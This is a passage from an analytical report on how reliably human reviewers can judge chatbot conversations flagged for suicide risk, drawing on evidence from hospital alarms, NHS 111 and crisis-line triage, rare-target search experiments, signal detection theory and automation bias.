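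The filter is also designed to certify, with 95% confidence, that the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine stays within a limit the user sets, such as 5%. It could do so on the benchmark's standard test data. With stricter calibration, it succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs, or 8 of 15 when the researchers used separate data to choose which settings to consider. They did not test how nurses would respond to the remaining alarms or whether patients would be safer.

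*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of nine studies, found that better alarm management mostly reduced the number of alarms and nurses' fatigue, but researchers rarely measured what happened to patients.

### From the bedside to the review queue

A nurse hears an alarm while washing another patient, and a doctor sees a reminder after opening a record for another reason. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at such moments. A chat reviewer's whole job is to judge the next flag in a queue, so interruption should be a much smaller problem, which means neither the 30% drop per reminder nor the nurses' delays apply directly to chats.

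People can miss a great deal even when nothing interrupts them. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) compared an AI model with technicians who analysed recordings from portable heart monitors that 14,606 patients wore for an average of two weeks. The technicians missed critical rhythm problems in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, while the model missed them in 3.2. The length of the recordings may have contributed to the technicians' errors, and long chats could cause reviewers similar difficulty. Laboratory experiments on rare targets test more directly whether people miss things simply because they are rare.

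Most flags in a review queue are false, as are most alarms in a hospital ward. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 flags in a row has good reason to expect that the next one is false too, and may read it less carefully. Nurses can correct for this because they know the patient and the type of alarm. A reviewer who sees only a "self-harm" flag has less information, so it would help if the flag also showed how likely and how urgent the danger was. But a true case with a low rating would then probably get even less attention.

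Chat companies could also adjust alerts for individual users, as hospitals can for patients. One patient in San Francisco set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because nobody had changed the standard settings to suit a known heart condition. A company could save reviewers' time by raising the alert threshold for a crime novelist's account, but the higher threshold might hide the signs if the novelist became suicidal.

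Filtering flags by machine before people see them is closer to existing medical practice. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025) describes software that removes episodes it considers false from implanted heart monitors' reports, so clinic staff never view them. A company filtering chats this way would need to limit the share of true cases lost, which is harder to measure than the share of dismissed flags that are true. Suppose a filter dismissed 80% of the weaker detector's 11.3 million weekly flags, and 5% of the dismissed flags were true cases. It would meet a 5% budget like the one Syed and Yasaei used, yet lose about 450,000 people, a third of the true cases the detector had caught.

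A filter that decides which conversations reviewers see should not be trained only on reviewers' past decisions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that software that learns from clinicians' responses to alerts may perpetuate their poor decisions. If tired reviewers had often dismissed indirect talk of suicide, the filter would learn to dismiss it before anyone could read it.

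The hospital evidence may apply most directly to the parents and friends whom a chatbot company notifies. Like nurses, they receive alerts while busy with other things, and a parent who has had four false alarms about a teenager may put off opening the next alert. Reviewers help keep later warnings credible by removing false alarms before anyone is notified, but each check also delays the message when the danger is real.

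## What telephone and text triage show about judging people at a distance

Staff on medical advice lines and crisis lines must judge from words alone how urgently a stranger needs help, often within minutes. They can't go and look at the patient, as a hospital nurse who doubts an alarm can. Their work is the closest human precedent for chat review. They can *under-triage* a case, which means rating it as less urgent than it is, or *over-triage* it, which means rating it as more urgent.

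### Two ratings of the same call

NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical advice, sorts more than 50,000 calls a day. A call handler without medical training first asks questions that appear on a screen. About half of callers then go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically phones them back and rates the urgency again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ratings for 98,946 calls and checked which patients went to an emergency department in the next 24 hours.

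| Rating tested | Measure | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care within 6 hours or sooner | Sensitivity | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Care within 1 hour or sooner | Specificity | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Care within 2 hours or sooner | Precision | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The clinicians raised far fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. Emergency departments later put 3,003 of these patients in their two most urgent categories. Call handlers had asked for care within an hour for 53% of them, and clinicians for only 23%. Clinicians had decided that 16% could wait longer than six hours.

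Some patients may have got worse after the call, so not every low rating was a mistake. The comparison also leaves out most callers whom handlers sent straight to emergency care or advised to look after themselves. Even so, a chat company that adds a more expert second reader to cut false alarms should expect that reader to miss some true cases.

The researchers counted patients who entered hospital within a day of getting a low rating. The individual clinician mattered more to this outcome than anything else they measured. All the clinicians used the same software, but after adjustment for symptoms, age, time of day and service, the odds of such an admission were about 16 times as high for clinicians near the top of the range as for those near the bottom. A review team's average error rate could hide equally large differences between reviewers.

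Calls of under five minutes had 66% higher odds of this outcome than calls of 10 to 15 minutes, and calls between midnight and 6 a.m. had 71% higher odds than afternoon calls. But short calls were no riskier when the researchers instead counted patients who had been rated low but whom an emergency department judged very urgent.

In Denmark, a panel of 24 doctors listened to 1,294 recorded calls for *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (2020). Nurses who used decision software seriously underestimated the urgency of 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses, who had less medical training, were more cautious and also overestimated urgency more often than the general practitioners, in 9.1% of calls.

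A service can catch more emergencies by responding to nearly everyone. In *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, a study of callers with suspected COVID-19, an ambulance line sent ambulances to 95% of those who later died or needed organ support, but also to 83% of the others. Callers who got an ambulance were only slightly more likely to have one of these outcomes than callers overall (12.5% versus 11.1%). NHS 111 was more selective with similar callers, according to *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*. It gave an urgent response to 40% of them, but missed 310 of the 1,200 who died or needed organ support.

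### Real patients and actors

In studies published by early 2010, telephone triage was safe for 97% of real patients who contacted out-of-hours services, and for 89% of those with highly urgent problems. When researchers had people pose as patients with high-risk symptoms, triage was safe in only 46% of calls.

The 97% figure is high partly because most callers aren't seriously ill, so even careless advice seldom harms them. The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to explain. Researchers may have written unusually difficult cases, and a real patient may volunteer a worrying detail that an actor mentions only when asked. Researchers studying real patients can also overlook bad advice that happened to do no harm.

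Dutch researchers had actors phone 17 out-of-hours centres, none of which realised the calls were staged. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* reports that staff reached the right outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. On average, they asked only 21% of the questions required by the agreed standard. The cases were of low or moderate urgency, which staff are known to judge less accurately than obvious emergencies. Some staff reached the right outcome without asking the question it depended on, so counting correct outcomes would have made them look safer than they were.

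Real callers can also correct a triage mistake by ignoring the advice they get. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, analysed 3.6 million calls from one English region. Of the patients whom NHS 111 told to look after themselves or see a primary care service, 11% went to an emergency department anyway, and Sexton and colleagues note that most of those had urgent needs. A chatbot user can't correct a reviewer's mistake this way, because they receive no advice when the reviewer dismisses their case.

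### Messages to the doctor

Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals. According to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians handle up to 20 messages and spend 50 minutes in the inbox each day. That is at least two and a half minutes per message. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read the messages first. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) notes that practices serving poorer American patients are often short of such staff, so interest is growing in software that flags emergencies.

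Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, tested such software at Cerebral, an American provider of online mental health care. A filter picks out messages containing any of 275 words and phrases, a statistical model scores them, and crisis specialists read those that score above a threshold. In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.55% of which pointed to a possible crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. The system caught 97.5% of the known crises, and 66% of its flags were correct.

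On a typical day, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's verdict was about 10 minutes. Before the system, responses took more than nine hours on average. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which ran only once every 10 minutes. Specialists typically gave a verdict within a minute of seeing a flag, but their task was easier than a chat reviewer's. The reported rates imply roughly 800 flags in the month, the messages were usually a sentence or two long, and each flag linked to the patient's medical record.

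The paper gives a specificity of 97.0%, but this must describe only messages that passed the phrase filter. If it applied to all messages, about 3,000 harmless ones would have been flagged, and precision would have been about 15%. A precision of 66% implies a specificity of about 99.7% for all messages. The sensitivity figure may also be too high, because the researchers counted a missed crisis only if other staff noticed it and passed it on.

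The same approach did much worse in an earlier test, with a specificity of 12%. That test included extra messages from the week before a patient's crisis, and the researchers suspect that harmless messages are harder to recognise when the sender is close to a crisis. A chat detector would have the same difficulty with someone who writes in despair every evening.

Language models can make finer distinctions than a phrase list, but their urgency ratings don't always match doctors'. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared seven models with emergency physicians on 39,375 cases from a Greek hospital. The best two matched the physician's rating on a five-level urgency scale 61.7% of the time. The study counted the physicians' ratings as correct, so some of the mismatches may have been the physicians' mistakes. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones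 have since replaced them.

### A queue in order of risk

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has ranked its queue since it launched in 2013. At first, software moved texters to the front if their opening messages contained any of 50 words, such as "die" or "suicide". Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) explains that this method raised false alarms over messages such as "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who described a dangerous act without using a listed word.

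The charity then trained a model on opening messages from texters whom counsellors had later rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the word list, and its miss rate was 13% lower. Its accuracy was 90.2%, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many texters were at high risk.

Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later version identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the charity could serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues report that machine learning cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The slowest quarter still waited 11 minutes or more, down from 35 minutes or more. These are the charity's own figures, and most are about eight years old.

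Counsellors no longer see the queue. They press a button, and the system connects them to the texter it has ranked most urgent. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using data to help people in distress get help faster* reports that this change also cut overall waits by about 30%, because staff had previously spent time reading the waiting messages.

If Crisis Text Line's model ranks someone too low, that person still reaches a counsellor if they stay in the queue. The 14% of people the model missed therefore waited longer. At a chatbot company with the same miss rate, the people missed would get no human review.

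Users can also learn to manipulate a ranking. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (Chiang, Law and Yip, 2024) describes Open Up, a text service for young people in Hong Kong. Its automated questionnaire rated 30% of the cases it screened as high-risk or in crisis, while counsellors gave that rating to 1% of the cases they screened. The service suspended the questionnaire after spot checks found that some users were exaggerating to jump the queue.

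### How many people one counsellor can help

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American national crisis line, connects people to more than 200 local centres. It has often received around 700,000 calls, texts and chats a month since late 2025, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). An audit for the US Congress, GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), gives its monthly performance from July 2022 to September 2025:

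| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |
| Average wait | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Written conversations last longer than calls, and fewer local centres staff them around the clock. National backup centres take over if no local centre answers a text or chat within five minutes, but they work only in English, so people who ask for Spanish wait until a Spanish-speaking counsellor is free. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) notes that in a survey covering 77% of centres, 71% of respondents reported staffing problems.

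Callers in Texas spent an average of 14 minutes 42 seconds with a counsellor in May 2024, according to Axios' *Texas improves 988 hotline answer rate but still lags behind* (2024). Chiang and colleagues give average times for text chats in Hong Kong by level of risk. The last column divides six productive hours a day by these times, to match the 30 hours a week in the staffing estimates.

| Conversation | Average time | Most per shift, one at a time |
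|---|---|---|
| Phone call, Texas | 15 minutes | 24 |
| Text chat, low risk | 50 minutes | 7 |
| Text chat, medium risk | 72 minutes | 5 |
| Text chat, high risk or crisis | 92 minutes | 4 |

These are upper limits, because counsellors also write notes, and some must be free for the line to answer within 40 seconds. If counsellors spent 70% of those hours on calls, each could take about 17 a shift. A chat reviewer who spends 10 minutes per case could review 36.

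Text counsellors can handle more people by holding several chats at once. During late-evening peaks, Open Up had three to five counsellors for 13 to 16 requests an hour. If every request had led to a chat of average length, 11 to 14 chats would have been open at any moment, or roughly three per counsellor. Over about two years, 42% of the people who accepted the service's terms left before a counsellor took their case.

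Crisis lines could not handle everyone a chatbot company might send them. The illustrative detector in the staffing estimates flags 1.35 million true cases a week, more than eight times the number of contacts the US 988 line receives, although those users live all over the world. Calling each of them once, for as long as the average Texas call, would take about 11,000 counsellors.

### When crisis lines send emergency services

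A 988 counsellor may call the emergency services only as a last resort, if the person at imminent risk can't or won't take steps to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way. Counsellors did so in 2.0% of almost 2 million calls to local centres, according to *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), an analysis from the organisation that runs the line. The Minnesota Department of Health reports that it happens in less than 1% of contacts in its state.

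The share is much higher among calls where counsellors think the caller is at imminent risk. Counsellors at the local centres sent help with the caller's agreement in 25% of these calls and without it in another 25%. In a further 8%, responders could not find the person. CBS News reports that 988 counsellors cannot track a caller's exact location.

Centres also differ in when they send help. Drapeau cites 2007 figures for four centres, where the share of calls that led to an emergency response ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect different callers, but the organisation concluded that the centres also differed substantially in how they defined or handled imminent risk.

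Clearer rules may have led counsellors to send help more often. Researchers who listened to calls in 2003 and 2004 found that counsellors sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. That finding led to national guidelines. In a 2012 study, counsellors sent help in 76 of 99 such attempts. The two studies covered different centres and collected their data differently, so the guidelines may not explain the whole increase.

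### Recognising distress and predicting suicide

Cerebral's specialists judged whether a message expressed possible suicidal thoughts or another crisis. A prediction model is meant to identify who will later attempt or die by suicide, which is far harder because most people who think about suicide don't go on to kill themselves.

GAO cites about 49,000 suicides in the United States in 2023, and an estimated 16.9 million adults and adolescents who seriously considered suicide in 2024. If a detector flagged all 16.9 million without false alarms, and everyone who died was among them, only about one in 345 of the people flagged would die by suicide within the year. Even among the 5.7 million who planned or attempted suicide, the figure would be about one in 116.

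Published prediction models have the same problem. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* summarises a 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues, which found that most models had good overall accuracy, at least 0.80, but that their accuracy in predicting future events was 0.01 or less. This means that at least 99 of every 100 people a typical model flagged did not have the predicted outcome.

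Clinical judgement has not solved the problem either. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (2021) describes reviews of 50 years of research, which found that even the best-established risk factors, including suicidal thoughts and past suicidal behaviour, gave predictions only slightly better than chance. It also cites reviews that found the risk scales clinicians use too inaccurate to be useful.

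The paper also cites a 2016 meta-analysis with a pooled *odds ratio* of 4.8, meaning the odds of suicide were 4.8 times as high for people rated high-risk as for the rest. If a quarter of 100,000 patients were rated high-risk, and 1 in 1,000 of the others died by suicide, there would be about 120 deaths in the high-risk group and 75 in the other. More than 99% of the high-risk patients would still survive, and almost two in five deaths would occur among people whom the rating would have led staff to put aside.

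Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think critics rely too heavily on precision. They would rather have models estimate each person's probability of suicide than sort people into high and low risk, and they argue that the right threshold depends on the clinical context. Their objection is reasonable, because a precision of 1% may be acceptable if the response is a kind question or a crisis line number, but hard to justify if it is a police visit.

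Reviewers should therefore not be judged by whether the people they escalate go on to attempt suicide, though they can fairly be expected to notice when someone states a plan. If two users write the same desperate message and only one later attempts suicide, reading the messages more carefully may not show in advance which one will.

### Asking the next question

Triage staff can at least ask questions, while a chat reviewer has only what the user has already written. In the Crisis Text Line conversations analysed for *Text Psychometrics* (2026), counsellors asked people in order about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means and whether they intended to act within 48 hours. If the answers pointed to high risk, a supervisor joined in and could contact the emergency services.

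Talking can also reduce the danger. In the 2012 study that Drapeau describes, counsellors judged that by the end of 192 of the 491 imminent-risk calls (39%), the risk had fallen enough to make a rescue unnecessary. A reviewer who had read a transcript of only the first few minutes might reasonably have escalated every one of those calls.

Triage staff can also refer a person to someone who can examine or treat them. An NHS 111 nurse who is unsure can arrange a same-day appointment, so the first rating doesn't have to be final. Crisis counsellors can refer people to local services, although Pew Charitable Trusts notes that centres have little information about what happens to them afterwards. Chat reviewers at OpenAI can alert a parent or a trusted contact, but only for users who have one on record.

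Reviewers do have one advantage, because they may be able to read weeks of conversations, while a counsellor often has only a quarter of an hour with a stranger. A long record can show that someone's despair has deepened since last month, but it may not show whether the person is alone tonight, which a counsellor could ask.

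## What experiments show about rare cases and machine advice

Triage records show that staff sometimes underestimate danger, but the records rarely show why. On a real shift, tiredness, the rarity of serious cases and the software's advice all affect staff's judgment at once. In an experiment, researchers can change one of these and hold the others constant.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published tests in which people watched for small, occasional signals. In the best known, a pointer moved around a clock-like dial in regular steps, and the watcher had to report any double step. Performance had clearly dropped after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.

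*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the decline in vigilance over time. Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also reduced it markedly. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that watchers became worse at telling signals from non-signals, with an average standardised effect of 0.71. The effect was smaller, 0.47, in the most common type of task that used letters, digits or other symbols.

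Chat reviewers probably suffer less from this decline than Mackworth's watchers did, because a message stays on the screen, while his signals vanished if nobody caught them. By 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) also cites research suggesting that the decline may not occur among professionals who read mammograms in a clinic, possibly because they care about the result. Short breaks still cost little, and moderators need them for other reasons.

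### Why people miss rare things

Rarity is the more serious problem. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images of simulated baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *low-prevalence effect* appears even when people can look for as long as they like.

Rarity also affects professionals. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, so gradually that only about 1% of the women whose images they read had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

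*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game with even rarer targets. Players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Searchers | Missed when common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated baggage | 7% (targets in 50% of images) | 30% (1%) |
| Radiologists, the same 50 cancers | 12% (50% of cases) | 30% (about 1%) |
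| Game players, illegal items | 8% (items above 1%) | 73% (items below 0.15%) |

The radiologists' two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one was real work and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have made the gap smaller. The researchers could not have run both conditions in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

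For a chat reviewer, the relevant prevalence is the share of true cases in the queue. With the weaker detector in the staffing table, 12% of flags are true, so a reviewer sees about one true case in every eight flags. Checking unflagged users for missed cases is much harder, because only about one in 6,600 is a true case. A queue can also contain many true cases but very few of a particular kind. A reviewer who sees open statements of suicidal intent every day might still miss a coded message, as the players missed the rarest items.

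Some of these misses may be accidental responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear when people can correct their last answer. An undo button would therefore be a sensible precaution, though it would not help a reviewer who never realises that a case was serious.

### A stricter threshold

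*Signal detection theory* distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss a true case. The reviewer may be unable to tell it from a harmless one, or may see the signs but want stronger evidence before acting. The theory models each case as producing some amount of evidence $x$ in the reviewer's mind. This evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of case, but averages 0 for harmless cases and $d'$ for true ones. The reviewer escalates when $x$ exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*.

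The distance $d'$ ("d prime") measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of case apart. Psychologists often call it sensitivity, but it differs from the share of true cases caught, which also depends on the criterion. Researchers can estimate it from two error rates:

$$d' = z(\text{share of true cases caught}) - z(\text{share of harmless cases wrongly marked})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. If true cases make up a share $p$ of the queue, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is:

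$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right)$$

As $p$ falls, the best criterion rises. Suppose a reviewer has a $d'$ of 2 and checks the weaker detector's flags, 12% of which are correct. The table compares a criterion halfway between the two averages with the one that gives the most correct verdicts.

| | Halfway criterion | Criterion with most correct verdicts |
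|---|---|---|
| True cases missed | 16% | 50% |
| Harmless cases wrongly marked | 16% | 2% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 84% | 92% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling true cases from harmless ones in both columns. Moving the criterion raises accuracy by eight percentage points but triples the number of missed people, from about 214,000 to 675,000 a week in the staffing example. A manager who rewarded accuracy alone would encourage this change. The halfway criterion is the better of the two if missing a true case is more than about three times as bad as wrongly escalating a harmless one.

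*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers used a stricter criterion for reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

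A stricter criterion may not explain all of the radiologists' misses. They wrongly recalled 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If only their criterion had changed, they would, by the formula for $d'$, have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. There were only 50 cancers, so chance could account for much of the gap. The radiologists may also have stopped searching sooner in the clinic.

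Vigilance researchers have disagreed over the same distinction. In many of their experiments, watchers raise almost no false alarms. If such a watcher becomes stricter, detections fall but false alarms barely can, so the formula wrongly shows a drop in $d'$. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this by asking participants to respond to names of four-legged animals. One group also saw similar "lures", the names of other creatures. Across all the words, participants seemed to lose some ability to discriminate. When the researchers compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, that loss disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think it would be wrong to dismiss every reported loss of discrimination.

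Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate can't show whether people have become stricter about what they report or have stopped taking in what they see. A company whose reviewers escalated fewer cases late in a shift would have the same problem. If the reviewers had become stricter, clearer instructions might help, but if they had stopped taking in what they read, they would need rest. To find out which had happened, the company would also have to know how the reviewers' false alarms had changed.

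### Does this apply to text?

Most of this evidence comes from studies using images. Caruso and colleagues covered searches through medical scans, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, which are all unlike a long conversation about someone's marriage.

The few experiments with written material have had conflicting results. In one, people did simulated clerical work on 300 emails, and cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. That fits the low-prevalence effect, although someone in the 1% group would have seen only about three attacks.

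*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people can broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. Participants read 240 short research proposals and decided whether an ethics board should allow each study. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have accepted earlier. In a simpler version, people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop this, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

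Feedback may explain the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects, and Caruso and colleagues report that people in this work became stricter about what counted when they were told after each item whether they were right, and more lenient when they were not. A person who has said "harmless" 50 times in a row may start to wonder whether they are missing something, unless feedback keeps confirming that the answer was correct. In visual search, people become stricter even without feedback, but feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift.

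Chat reviewers seldom learn what happened to a user, so they could drift in the direction Levari found and start to treat ordinary sadness as danger. But if a supervisor mostly criticizes them for needless escalations, that feedback would push them toward a stricter standard for what counts as danger. Neither experiment on text used conversations or trained reviewers, so a company would have to measure which way its own reviewers drift.

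### Planted cases, feedback and votes

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and several obvious ones failed. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it, and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at did not help. Filming them improved detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven changes in 2007, and only a short burst of common targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets. It also caused more false alarms.

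In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find more rare targets when extra ones are mixed into the task. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of those Ts when a block of 250 ordinary displays also included 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

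When students searched for both a T and an O, planting extra letters helped them most with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Airports already project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags to train and test their staff. A chat company could do the same with invented conversations, but if most of them contained an open statement of intent, reviewers might get no better at noticing indirect ones. The method also may not improve on existing practice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

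Telling people that they are doing badly can change their criterion for reporting a target without making them better at detecting it. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Some were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity ($d'$) did not change significantly. False feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms and did not reduce misses. Truthfully stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses, while signing a pledge to do one's best helped only in a search for letters. Each condition had about 20 people, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

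Adding more reviewers can make matters worse if the final verdict goes to a majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each of three people independently catches a share $q$ of true cases, the majority catches:

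$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

This exceeds $q$ only when $q$ is above one half. Three reviewers who each catch 90% of true cases would together catch 97%, but three who each catch 40% would catch 35%.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also labelled images with known answers and got feedback on them. For some users 20% of these known images were cancerous, and for others 50%. The 50% mix led users to miss fewer cancerous images and raise more false alarms, even though 20% of the images that needed labels were cancerous in both groups.

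Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped too. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates, then corrected the average $p$ for the crowd's habit of underestimating rare positives:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

The researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the images with known answers. With the 20% mix, simple yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells. The full procedure, which also corrected each person's estimates before averaging them, missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%. Correcting individuals without the final adjustment still missed more than half. A chat company could copy the method only if it had a set of conversations with answers it trusted, which are much harder to get than verified images of blood cells.

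### A trial in which AI helped

Researchers can eventually check most breast cancer screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and helped radiologists detect cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

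| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancers* are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) work out to about 82 women with AI and 93 without. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial shows that AI support was no worse on this measure. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. An interim analysis had found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

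The trial did not test why the combination worked, but several features of screening probably helped. Radiologists confirm a suspected cancer with a biopsy, so developers can train and test software on verified answers. Gommers and colleagues could also count missed cancers by following the women for two years. Tumours look much the same from one year to the next, whereas users may learn to describe suicidal thoughts in code. No equivalent of a biopsy can confirm that a user is suicidal, and most suicidal users never make an attempt that would confirm the reviewer's concern.

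A radiologist also still read every examination. AI could replace only the second reader, so it could cut the reading by at most about half. The same arrangement for ChatGPT would require at least one person to read every user's conversations. Companies instead use software to decide which conversations nobody reads, and the Swedish result doesn't show whether that is safe.

### When the machine is wrong

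Software can also mislead the people who check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict when one should have relied on one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category, supposedly suggested by AI, on the standard scale for breast imaging. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated another 40, 12 of which had wrong suggestions.

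| Radiologists' experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The radiologists had to pick one of several categories, so some of these errors may have been small. Wrong advice was also much more common in the experiment than it would be with a good product.

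Reviewers can also treat a software label as advice. A reviewer who sees "self-harm: low risk" above a conversation may look for reasons to agree, and the more accurate the software usually is, the less practice the reviewer gets at disagreeing. When risky conversations are rare, reviewers tend to require stronger evidence before they call one risky. Agreeing with a "low risk" label adds to this tendency, while agreeing with a "high risk" label works against it.

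Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions, which is what chat reviewers do, than at creating content.

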